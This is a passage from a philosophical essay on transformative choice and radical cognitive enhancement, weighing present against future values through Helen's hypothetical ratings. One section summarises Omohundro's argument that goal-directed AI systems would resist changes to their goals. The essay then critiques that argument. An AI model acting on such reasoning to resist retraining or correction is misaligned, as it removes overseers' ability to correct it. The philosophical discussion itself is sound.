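X is mainly event-based, since the procedure would change Helen even if a surgeon performed it by mistake. But she might commit herself to becoming an enhanced person and come to see that as part of who she is. That would give her present self a reason in favour of X, which bears on the personal problem. However, her ratings show that she strongly prefers M to X, so her existing reasons already seem to settle the matter. Commitment could matter more for someone who found the two options roughly equal, or who knew too little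 about X to rank them.

### Experiences a person has had before

Paul attributes the difficulty of choosing authentically to the newness of an experience. On her account, a former vampire who had become human again would not face this difficulty when considering a second bite, because she would already know what being a vampire is like. A more recent argument is that the difficulty arises whenever someone is about to become different, even if she is returning to a way of life she knows.

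Part of the argument is that people partly rebuild past experiences when they remember them, using their current attitudes to fill the gaps. In studies by the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues, the more people's evaluations of an event had shifted, the less accurately they remembered how they had felt about it. They mostly misremembered how strong the feeling had been, and rarely mistook a good feeling for a bad one.

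The other part would hold even if memory were perfect. Someone who adored ornate paintings at twenty may find them silly at fifty. She remembers admiring them but can no longer see what there was to admire. If an authentic choice requires her to grasp the value of each future for herself, she can't authentically choose to get her old taste back, even though she had it for years.

Suppose Helen took X and the AI then offered to restore her old mind. She would remember her old life, perhaps in great detail, but she would now rate it at 20 and might not see why it had seemed worth 60. Having lived both lives, she would have solved most of her epistemic problem, but she still could not choose authentically in Paul's sense. This can also count against Paul's standard. If it rules out an authentic return to a taste someone had for years, it may be too strict for ordinary decisions as well.

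### What an accurate forecast would settle

An AI forecast would help most with the epistemic problem. Paul herself allows for this kind of help in an exception she calls reflective replacement. When science can establish very accurately how good or bad an experience would be for someone, that person can rely on the finding and still choose rationally and authentically. For example, a person can reasonably refuse heroin without having tried it.

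A forecast that Helen would rate X at 90 would work the same way. In the earlier calculation, *p* would rise to nearly 1 and the expected rating of X to nearly 90, well above the 75 for M. She still wouldn't know what life after X was like, but she would have the number she was missing. However, before anyone had taken X, the AI could only base its forecast on smaller changes or on a model of her brain, and nobody could check the result against a real case. Its forecasts would deserve more trust once other people had taken X.

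Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not solve the personal problem. A forecast can settle whether to take heroin because the person wants to avoid a miserable future both now and later, but Helen's present and enhanced selves disagree. Chang suggests that learning about her future preferences might change Helen's present ones. This would happen for some people, but Helen still gives X a 30 after seeing the forecast. She now knows that she and her enhanced self are 60 points apart, so she can no longer hope that they would agree once she knew more.

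Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit a fortune and expects that he may lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. He objects to becoming the older man because he already has a fairly good idea of what that man will want. Helen could accept every number in the AI's forecast and still object to X for the same reason.

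## The case for serving present values

If Helen goes by her present values, only the first column of her table matters. She takes M, and an AI acting for her would arrange it. The 90 she would give X afterwards counts only insofar as she cares now about being satisfied later, and her present score of 30 for X already includes that concern.

People can still change under this rule. Someone whose first column had a 95 for X would take X. The rule also allows for correcting false beliefs, as in the case of Fred and the diamond.

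### No other values to choose from

Anyone making a choice needs a standard for judging the options. Blackford considers as possible standards the values a person has now, the values she expects to have later, and values that would have authority over her whatever she thought of them. He finds it plausible that she can only use her present values.

Blackford argues mainly against the idea of authoritative values. His example is Ted Chu's manifesto *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, which urges humanity to create "cosmic beings" that would carry evolution forward across the universe. Chu thinks human happiness is a great goal only if it serves this larger purpose. Blackford replies that no such obligation comes from human laws, moral systems or common desires, and that Chu doesn't believe in a God who gives commands. Blackford sees no reason for people to adopt the goal unless it serves,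 at least indirectly, something they already value. Helen could give the same answer to anyone who told her that enhanced values were simply better than hers.

But even if no values have that kind of authority, Helen could decide to defer to her enhanced self, much as a patient defers to a doctor. A defender of present values would reply that Helen needs a reason to defer that appeals to something she cares about now. This seems right, but it only shows that her reasoning has to start from her present values. If she already wanted to live by whatever values a more capable mind would have, she could choose X on that basis.

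The argument is also weaker when an AI makes the choice. Helen can reason only from the values she has, but developers could build an AI to serve her later ones. A defender of present values needs a further premise to explain why they shouldn't, such as Helen's right to run her own life.

### Human standards and enhanced judges

Agar, who distinguished moderate from radical enhancement, thinks human beings should judge enhancements by human standards. He calls this the anthropocentric ideal. It is closely related to his species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another.

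In *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher contrasts Agar's ideal with an "objective" one. On the objective ideal, more of a useful capacity never makes a person's life worse, though each addition may help less than the last. On Agar's ideal, further additions can eventually do harm, so an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life while an extra 500 made it worse. Helen's present ratings follow the same pattern, since she gives R 60, M 70 and X 30.

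Agar explains the fall using the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. In chess, prize money is an external good because it results from playing well, while working out a strategy is an internal good because it is part of playing. A radically enhanced player might win more money but lose some of what makes the game worth playing for a human being. Agar adds that people care most about achievements they can more or less accurately imagine as their own. An amateur can follow Garry Kasparov's notes on a game, but nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as the computer Deep Blue did when it beat him.

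Danaher objects, in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), that this explains what people happen to find interesting but doesn't show what they ought to value. He can also easily imagine a superhuman marathon, since he can imagine running very fast and for a very long time. These are good objections to a claim about all human beings, but they matter less in Helen's case. If she values playing chess the way humans play it, that is one of her present preferences, so it already counts under the rule.

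Agar makes a separate argument about authority in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), starting from the way parents treat children. Parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well the child argues for it, because the future adult will be better informed and might reject the choice. Agar doesn't think an enhanced Helen has the same authority over Helen now, even though she would also be better informed. He thinks the adult's view counts because most children want to grow up. An adult who doesn't expect to undergo radical enhancement can refuse to let an imagined superior mind decide whether her love for her husband or for Jane Austen's novels is worthless. Agar thinks his own values would make it a mistake for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, though he doesn't consider either objectively inferior.

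Agar says that adults who expect radical enhancement should have their choices judged by what the enhanced self would know. This test is hard to apply to someone who hasn't decided yet. Helen can't use it to decide whether to take X, because she would first have to know whether she was going to take it. She can say only that she doesn't want X in the way most children want to grow up.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue from childhood that it might be good for adults to keep growing. Children's minds grow enormously and their personalities change, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, examines Agar's reply that adulthood brings a long period of fairly settled interests. Agar thinks gaining this stability makes up for losing the interests of childhood, but an adult who kept enhancing her mind would give it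 up. Davies agrees that stability is valuable, but sees no reason why people must settle at the level they reach now, since a person could enhance herself for a while and then stop.

### Personal values instead of human ones

Helen's values don't need to be typically human for her to have a reason to protect them. Davies imagines a young radical who fears she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are human, but she still has reason to resist becoming one. Blackford also doubts that humans share a rich set of values. If they do, he suggests, those values may include a dislike of human limits, which would be a reason for enhancement.

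Davies therefore restates Agar's argument in terms of what matters to the individual, and compares it with the view of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought people have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. If someone could destroy a beautiful statue to make a finer one, the gain in beauty wouldn't settle whether they should. Close relationships are the most persuasive case. A woman who values her husband's company doesn't look for a man whose company would be slightly better.

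Agar predicts that radical cognitive enhancement would damage a couple's relationship. If only one partner were enhanced, the pleasures they shared would become too simple for that partner. If both were, their interests might diverge. Davies thinks Agar exaggerates. An enhanced music lover might give up Bach for something far more complex, but she would probably still love music, and so might her enhanced partner. Even if only one of them were enhanced, they could still enjoy food, sex and travel together. Davies concludes that the risk gives many people a reason to hesitate, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

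Following present values protects bad values as well as good ones. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Agar's books notes that segregationists in the American South also saw social change as a threat to their fundamental values, and could have defended themselves much as Agar does. Blackford similarly argues that if earlier generations had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would change, they might have prevented changes that people now welcome. The problem is less serious for Helen than for a government, because her choice is mostly about her own life, but she should still ask whether she would be better off without some of the values she is protecting.

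### Living longer

Agar's worry about losing what one cares about applies much more to cognitive enhancement than to a longer life, although he once argued that people who stopped ageing would become terrified of accidents. In his view, a drive to the cinema would risk centuries of life instead of decades, so they would stay at home and their relationships would suffer. Davies replies that people rarely weigh small risks so carefully and would still strongly need company.

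Davies also points out that even if the prediction were right, the fear would change what people do without changing what they value, whereas enhancement could change their values. He gives the example of Petra, who wants to hunt tigers. If she learns that hunting them is illegal, she may give up the plan but still wish she could go. If she becomes convinced that hunting is cruel, she no longer wants to. Someone who avoids the cinema because she fears a car crash is like Petra in the first case, since she loves her husband as much as before, while someone who comes to find her marriage trivial after a cognitive enhancement is like Petra in the second.

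Agar says his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. Suppose Helen could have two hundred healthy years with the mind she has now. The treatment itself would not change her basic preferences, so her present and later selves would have much less to disagree about. She would probably change a great deal over two hundred years anyway, as people already do over a few decades, but that is an objection to the treatment only if she would rather die than change.

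### Why an agent would keep its goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-directed AI systems would usually try to stop anyone from altering their goals. Such a system predicts the results of each available action and scores them by its current goals, even when the action is changing those goals.

Suppose a system has goals *U* and could switch to goals *V*. If it keeps *U*, it will later choose action *a*, the best available action by the standard of *U*. If it switches, it will choose *b*, the best by the standard of *V*. Since nothing available scores higher on *U* than *a* does,

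*U*(*b*) ≤ *U*(*a*).

The system uses its current utility function, *U*, to decide whether to switch to another, so it can't expect to gain from the switch and may lose a great deal. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration.

The inequality assumes that the same actions are available either way, but an enhancement would add new ones. After M, Helen could do things she can't do now, and some might serve her present aims better than anything currently open to her. That could make M worth taking even if her values shifted slightly. X would give her far greater abilities, but she might use them for purposes she doesn't now share. Omohundro also allowed for agents whose goals are partly about their own goals, as people's often are. Giang,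 who wishes he valued seriousness a little less, could have a reason by his own present standards to change.

As a defence of the rule, though, the argument is close to circular, because it assumes that an agent judges every change by its current goals, which is what the rule recommends. Once Helen had taken X, she would also have the same reason to refuse to go back. The argument explains why people tend to protect the values they have, but not why the values Helen has today should have special importance.

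### Which present preferences still count

Some of Helen's objections to X may disappear when she looks at them more closely. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. A person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. If she no longer does, she loses nothing by staying on the beach. A mother, by contrast, wants her children to be safe even if she stops caring about them.

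Suppose Helen rates X lower because she would give up singing in her choir and stop caring about her brother. If she wants to sing only for as long as she enjoys it, losing interest in the choir is no loss by her present standards, and she should raise her rating. Her objection about her brother probably still stands.

X is 40 points behind M. If her rating of M needs no correction, X would win only if correcting for preferences like the one about the choir added more than 40 points to its rating. A correction of 25 points would raise X from 30 to 55, and she would still prefer both M and R. A correction of 35 points would raise it to 65, above R but still below M.

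Even an unconditional preference may lose its claim once the person has changed. Parfit describes a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. The man now has no interest in poetry, and it seems odd to say that he has a reason to write poems. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, attributes to Parfit the general thesis that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, and doubts his case for it. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, argues that every reasonable position on past preferences creates new problems for people who think morality is about satisfying preferences.

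If Parfit is right, Helen's present preferences can guide the choice but have little authority over her once she has taken X. She might still owe something to other people. If she promises now to look after her brother, she will have a reason to keep the promise because he is relying on it, even if she stops caring about him.

Parfit also denied that a person's actual preferences determine how well her life would go in other possible circumstances, according to *Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons* (2020), a guide edited by Andrea Sauchelli. On that view, X might give Helen a very good life even though she now rates that life at 30. A defender of present values can accept this. People often choose a life that isn't the best one for them, as when they give up a career to care for a parent, and Helen may care more about her brother than about how satisfied she will be.

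### Being open to change

Most people don't want their values to stay exactly as they are. Blackford notes that children generally want to grow up, even though they sense their priorities will change, and that people train as doctors or join the army knowing it will change them. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this "aspiration": a medical student, for example, may want to acquire a doctor's values before she knows exactly what they are.

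This makes the rule much less rigid. If Helen wants to become someone who loves difficult music, she has a reason to accept an enhancement that would give her that taste. But because her openness is one of her present values, it supports only changes she is open to now. She can be eager to develop new tastes and still not want to stop caring about her brother. Her scores of 70 for M and 30 for X suggest that the limit of her openness lies somewhere between the two.

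Blackford thinks openness doesn't solve the problem of radical enhancement, at least for now. A medical student can watch doctors at work, but Helen has no radically enhanced people to watch, so he calls the change "doubly unknown", both transformative and unprecedented. The change would therefore be less like aspiration than what Callard calls an adventure, such as a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself". Blackford recommends starting with moderate enhancement and stopping to take stock at each stage, though each stage would also change Helen, the person taking stock.

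### Is it just a bias towards the familiar?

Helen may be favouring her present values only because she is used to them. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one study they describe, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the first group's.

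Their reversal test is meant to detect this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a trait would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias, because most levels of most traits aren't better than those on either side.

Suppose a friend of Helen's refuses even M, but wouldn't want a worse memory either. She could answer the challenge by pointing to the difficulty of adjusting to a change. Bostrom and Ord accept that kind of answer in some cases, such as making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles. For memory, they would apply a second version of the test. A chemical in the water is about to damage her memory, and a permanent treatment would exactly offset the damage. She would presumably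 take it. Years later the chemical disappears, and her memory starts to improve beyond its original level. If she wouldn't poison herself to stop the improvement, she doesn't seem to object to having a better memory.

This is a good argument for M but a much weaker one against Helen's refusal of X. She already accepts a better memory and only thinks that an increase can go too far. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a best one. The test would be a stronger objection to Helen's position if she accepted M but refused even a slight improvement beyond it, because she would have to explain why the best memory for her happened to match that of the most gifted people alive. Agar faces the same question if he wants to draw a line close to the present human limit.

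The test works differently on motives. Helen, for example, wouldn't want a procedure that made her care much less about her old friends, or one that made her care so much that she neglected everyone else. If asked why her present level of concern is best, she can say that she is judging by that concern, and that changing it either way would lead her to make choices she now thinks are wrong. Someone who cared half as much could say the same about her own level. Each judges by the concern she already has, so we would expect her to find her own level about right, and the test gives no reason to suspect bias. But their answers don't show that either level is good.

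Some motives are easier to test because a person can judge them by their effect on other things she wants. If anxiety keeps Helen from seeing her friends, she has a reason to reduce it that doesn't depend on how much she values being anxious. Bostrom and Ord suggest applying the test to emotional well-being and the ability to concentrate, where it can work much as it does for memory.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that people can meet its burden of proof in a way the two missed. Bostrom and Ord also discuss an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that this may reflect attachment to the gifts, which needn't be irrational,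 rather than bias. Helen may be attached to her present life in the same way. If so, she has no mistake to correct, and her ratings should count this attachment among her preferences.

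## The case for serving the enhanced person's values

Helen will live with the result of her choice as the person it makes her. One rule therefore scores each option by the utility that person would assign to it. It uses only the diagonal utilities (60 for R, 75 for M and 90 for X), so it picks X. The rule excludes the 30 Helen gives X today because she will no longer hold that view once she is living that life.

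As it stands, the rule is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a clinic offered Helen a fourth option, a procedure that left her life and abilities as they are but made her rate them at 95. The rule would rank this above X, and few people would agree. Anyone who defends the rule needs a reason to trust her rating of 90 after X that doesn't apply equally to the 95. The usual reason is that X would make Helen a better judge than she is now.

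### Judges who know both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. He thought a fool who disagrees with Socrates does so because the fool knows only one side of the question. By this reasoning, the enhanced person is better placed to compare the two lives, because she would remember life before enhancement, while the present person has no experience of life after it.

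Bostrom makes the same kind of argument about long life. Someone of 20 may see little point in living past 90, but a mentally intact 90-year-old can better judge whether another year is worth having. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. He extends the argument to the mind by observing that people with unusual musical or intellectual gifts seem at least as keen as less gifted people to develop their abilities further. This suggests that abilities beyond the present human range would also be worth having.

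This last step is weak. Bostrom says it rests on anecdote and personal observation, and that some people may have developed a gift because they already cared unusually strongly about it. He also accepts that approval from the best available judges doesn't prove that something is valuable, since even they are imperfectly rational and informed.

Bostrom's comparison with growing up is more persuasive. Children find it hard to understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and he suggests that people today may be in the same position towards emotions they can't yet feel. If human beings normally matured into posthumans, he argues, we would think it a misfortune to stop at our present level. So a judge can change a great deal and still be worth listening to. But people also change a great deal when they join a cult, and Helen can't tell from the comparison which of the two X resembles.

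Mill also required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both kinds of pleasure, as well as acquainted with both. Helen after X would give her old life a 20. If X had left her unable to enjoy a choir rehearsal, she would be no better qualified to rate that life than someone who has lost their sense of taste is to review restaurants. An enhancement that added new capacities and preserved the old ones would meet Mill's condition much better.

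Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that people can't agree to values that strike them as alien. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can decide to try it because she knows she likes flying and taking risks. Vaccari thinks the case for becoming posthuman needs the same continuity with present values, and that Bostrom fails to establish it. This is more of a problem if Helen has to see for herself why X is good than if she is deferring to an expert, because people often follow expert advice they can't fully assess. But they usually have some independent evidence that the expert is reliable, and Helen has none about enhanced people.

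### What dementia suggests about capacity

Dementia tests the argument from competence, because the earlier self is the more capable one. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient known as Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and read mystery novels by skipping around the pages. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if she had signed a document, while still competent, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after the dementia began.

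He thought they should follow the document. Margo still had experiential interests, such as enjoying herself. But her critical interests, which concerned the kind of life she thought it good to lead, came from the time when she could still think about her life as a whole. She had since lost the capacity for autonomy, so she could not replace her earlier decision with a new one.

Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, disagreed. The woman in the hospital bed enjoys her life and no longer cares about the convictions behind the document, so letting her die would harm her for the sake of values she doesn't have. Dresser also doubted that healthy people know enough about living with dementia to decide in advance. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between the two in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Many patients can still value things, which involves more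 than wanting them. A woman who can't plan her week may still care about being useful to others and think she would be worse off if she stopped caring. Jaworska thought that as long as a patient can value things in this way, carers should respect what she values now.

If Dworkin favours the earlier Margo because she had greater capacities, the same reason seems to favour the later Helen. Someone who defers to the more capable self in Margo's case can't consistently defer to the less capable self in Helen's, unless something other than capacity explains the difference.

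Dworkin's argument needs only a threshold of competence. Margo had fallen below the level needed to run her own life, but Helen is well above it today and would be further above it after X. Societies generally treat competence this way among adults. A brilliant surgeon has no right to overrule her less brilliant brother about his career. On this reading, the dementia case gives enhanced Helen no authority over the choice Helen makes today, though it does give her authority after X. Margo could not revoke her document, but enhanced Helen could revoke anything Helen writes now, so a self-binding directive would be harder to justify for her than for Margo.

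Dresser's view doesn't settle the question either. Her concern for the person who has to live with the result supports serving the enhanced Helen's values. But she also wanted doctors to treat the patient in front of them, and before the procedure that patient is the present Helen.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Helen could argue more simply that she should take X because she will be glad she did. People often reason this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. She then gives cases where the same reasoning goes wrong.

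In one example Harman discusses, a fourteen-year-old is thinking about having a baby. She can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had him. Harman thinks this gladness would be entirely reasonable, but that having the baby now would still be a mistake because waiting would be much better. The girl's later preference for having had him would be reasonable because it would come from love for a particular child. She doesn't love him yet, so the same preference would not be reasonable for her now.

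Harman concludes that future gladness is evidence for a choice, but that other facts can defeat this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when a drug warps someone's judgment, or it may rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. In the case closest to Helen's, someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. The training would make them tough and respectful, and they would come to value those traits. Harman thinks this prediction is no reason to enlist. Helen's rating of 90 could reflect the same kind of gladness, since someone who rates her old life at 20 may well find it hard to identify with the woman who lived it.

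The enhanced person would be very glad of the change, but that doesn't strengthen the case for serving her values. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can only just cope. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would be more intensely glad of her choice than if she had stopped at four, because love is a stronger feeling than prudence.

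These objections apply less to one part of Helen's table. After M she will prefer X, 80 to 75, and slightly regret having stopped, whereas after X she will have no such regret. Harman considers the principle that a person should do something if she would be glad to have done it and would regret not having done it. None of Harman's main cases counts against this principle, although she leaves open whether other cases might. When Helen prefers X after M, she hasn't taken X yet, so she can't be attached to life after X or have lost touch with the alternative. M has changed her too, but only within roughly the human range. Her 80 is therefore better evidence for X than the 90, even though it is lower and puts X only five points ahead.

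### When the change produces the approval

A person's approval of a change can count as evidence in its favor even if the change produced that approval. Learning to read makes people glad they can read, and nobody dismisses their opinion for that reason. Critics of the rule may object that such approval proves nothing, but this is a concern only for changes that would have produced approval whatever the new life was like.

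Agar illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Aliens take over people's minds and bodies while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values, which they cannot question. They have lost love and ambition, and they think life is far better without the pain that love and ambition brought. They set out to convert everyone else.

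The reviewer is unimpressed, and suggests that the early Christians must have looked just as brainwashed to the Romans. This is a fair warning against treating every enthusiastic convert as a victim. But Christians could doubt, argue and leave the faith, unlike the people in the film. So Helen would want to know whether enhanced people could still criticize their enhancement. If a few said it had been a mistake, the approval of the others would be worth more.

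Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers a milder version of the problem, a woman's choice of whether to become a mother. She thinks the woman can decide rationally by relying on what other people tell her about motherhood. One objection is that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and may mistake this for evidence that having children was the better choice. An enhanced person could make the same mistake about her enhancement, even if nobody had tampered with her judgment.

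The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. He didn't choose this shift and doesn't notice it. Elster thought such preferences a poor guide to a person's welfare, and contrasted them with preferences that people deliberately cultivate or acquire by learning. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the term more broadly, in a theorem about where such preferences lead.)

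Helen's 90 for her life after X is not much like the fox's judgment that the grapes he can't reach are sour, because X would give her more options and she would be rating something she has. The 20 she would then give her old life is closer to the fox's judgment. If she could never go back, it would be convenient to believe that she had left nothing worth having.

### The "as judged by themselves" test

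Governments face a version of Helen's problem when they use nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented without removing any. A cafeteria might list its healthier dishes first, for example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". This means asking whether people would approve of the nudge afterwards if they were fully informed and free of bias.

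Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, acknowledge that the test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. They suggest that some measure of welfare might decide between the options, though such different lives may be hard to compare.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, responds to an earlier manuscript by the two and tries to repair the test. He shows that the obvious repair, requiring approval both before and after the nudge, isn't enough. In his example, someone slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying childless, 128 to 120. As a parent, they would rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They would approve of a nudge toward parenthood at both times, yet it would take them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. The rule that scores each option by the self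 it produces gets this case right because it compares 120 with 12, which measures how highly the person values the resulting life rather than whether they are glad of the choice.

Pettigrew's own proposal keeps both tests, before and after, but replaces the person's ratings at each time with a weighted average of their ratings over their life. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, parenthood in this case scores

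¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

which is less than the 120 for staying childless, so the nudge fails.

The repair works less well on the case that prompted it. Someone prefers staying childless to becoming a parent, 12 to 8, but as a parent would rate parenthood at 128. Pettigrew first says that it seems wrong for a government to nudge this person into adopting. With the same weights, though, parenthood scores 38 against 12, and he concludes that the nudge would be legitimate. A high enough rating from the later self can still override the present person's preference, and in this case parenthood would come out ahead in the test before the nudge if the future self had any weight above one thirtieth.

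Helen's numbers are less extreme. With the same weights, X scores 45 and M about 71 before the procedure, so a nudge from M towards X would fail.

### Patients and the public

Health economists have studied a similar dispute for decades. They compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year of full health as 1 and a year with an illness as some fraction of that. Someone has to choose the fraction, and the public usually gives a lower figure than patients do, as with the disabilities and illnesses described earlier. Suppose the public rates a year with some condition at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.9. A cure that gives someone ten healthy years instead of ten with the condition is then worth 4 QALYs by the public's figure but only 1 by the patients'.

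Kahneman (2008) noted in a lecture that the UK, like most other places, asks the public to value health conditions. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, still bases its values on public preferences. The usual justification is that the public pays for the service, and that people who don't yet know which illness they will get can divide the money fairly. Using patients' figures would also penalize people for coping well, since a cure looks less valuable when patients have adapted. Sweden's medicines agency instead prefers values from people who have the condition. The arguments for using the public's figures are mainly about sharing a budget, so they don't show that Helen should trust her present ratings when she is choosing for herself.

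A study of colostomies bears more directly on her case. A colostomy diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) asked 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public how much lifespan they would give up to avoid living with a colostomy. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did.

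The former patients had lived both ways, as Mill required of his judges, and they sided with people who had never had a colostomy. The researchers suggest that they may have relied on a theory of how the colostomy had affected them rather than on accurate memory. *Happily hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports that, over the six months after surgery, patients adapted to a permanent colostomy but not to one that surgeons might reverse. The former patients had all had the reversible kind, so they may instead have remembered correctly that they were unhappy. The permanent cases fit the pattern Elster described, in which people make peace with what they can't change.

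After X, Helen would be like a former patient looking back on her old life. Her 20 for R might come more from a theory about unenhanced people than from her memory of being one. This weakens the argument that she would be the better judge because she had known both lives. It doesn't affect the rule's scores, which use the 60 she gives R while living it.

Those scores have a different weakness. *It must be awful for them* suggests that patients and the public may disagree because they start from different reference points, without either group being wrong. People judge a state as a gain or loss from what they are used to, and differences far from that point seem smaller. If enhanced Helen measured her life from a new reference point, her 90 and present Helen's 60 might not be on the same scale.

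## Weighing the earlier and the later self together

Pettigrew thinks Helen can weigh her present values and her enhanced ones together. He treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions now and will later pass that power to a future self. Since its decisions affect later selves, it owes their values some weight, though it may give its own a bit more. His rule for combining the selves' values is the aggregate utility solution.

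### The formula

Let *s* stand for one way Helen's life might go, including how her values would change along the way. The score of an option *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) × [*α*₁*U*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*s*)].

*P*(*s* | *a*) is how likely Helen now thinks that life is if she chooses *a*. Each *U* is the utility that one of her selves in that life would assign to it, and each *α* is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can differ from one possible life to another. So Helen takes the weighted average of her selves' ratings of each possible life, multiplies it by that life's probability, and adds up the results.

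The only beliefs in the formula are her present ones. If she learns what her later selves will believe, she can treat it as evidence and update her own beliefs. Pettigrew compares this to deciding on behalf of a group. The members can't complain if the decider uses the best-informed beliefs she has, because everyone wants accurate beliefs, but they could complain if she used only her own values.

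A self's rating of a life counts only if that self exists in that life, so the formula leaves out the 20 that enhanced Helen would give R. Bykvist's theory of prudence, which Pettigrew considers the work closest to his own project, leaves it out too. The formula does count the 30 that Helen gives X today. One might object that she hasn't lived that life yet, but if she takes X, the 30 is a judgment she actually made about a life she went on to lead.

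### Helen's scores

Suppose Helen gives her present self a weight of *w* and the self that each option produces a weight of 1 − *w*, and ignores her past selves. Then:

- R scores 60*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60.
- M scores 70*w* + 75(1 − *w*) = 75 − 5*w*.
- X scores 30*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 60*w*.

X beats M only when *w* is below 3/11, or about 0.27.

| Weight on the present self | R | M | X |
|---|---|---|---|
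| 0 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 74 | 78 |
| 3/11 | 60 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

The scores in the top row match those under the rule of serving the enhanced person's values, and the scores in the bottom row match those under the rule of serving present values. M scores better than R at every weight.

Aneri, the would-be police officer, can give her present self much more weight than Helen can and still choose to change. Pettigrew supposes that Aneri rates police work at 3 now but would rate it at 10 once she had the job, while she rates conservation work at 5 throughout. If she joined the police, she would lose 2 points by her present standards and gain 5 by her later ones, so she should join if her present self's weight is below 5/7. Helen would lose 40 points and gain only 15 by choosing X over M.

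### Why take an average?

Pettigrew argues that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Suppose Helen now rates M at 70 and X at 30, but would rate them at 30 and 90 after X, and the proposed compromise is 50 and 50. If we plot each pair of ratings as a point on a graph, the compromise is a distance of 28.3 from her current ratings and 44.7 from her later ones. The pair 54.6 and 53.1 is closer to both, at 27.7 and 44.4, so neither self has a reason to prefer 50 and 50.

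This second pair is a weighted average. A theorem shows that every compromise except a weighted average has the same defect. The proof uses straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends separately. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it is compatible with giving one self all the weight.

Pettigrew considers and rejects three simpler solutions. One says that a person's basic preferences never really change. The best version of this view rates each moment of a life by the preferences the person has at that moment. He thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, because Aneri would have to join the police however much the job changed her, as long as it suited the new Aneri slightly better.

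Another proposal is to follow higher-order preferences. If a man prefers being childless but wishes he preferred being a parent, he could resolve the conflict by changing either preference, and Pettigrew sees no reason why the higher-order one should always take priority. The remaining proposal treats every change in values as a change of belief about what is objectively valuable. Helen could then handle a change in her values like any other change of belief, but only if a single correct set of values exists, which Pettigrew finds implausible.

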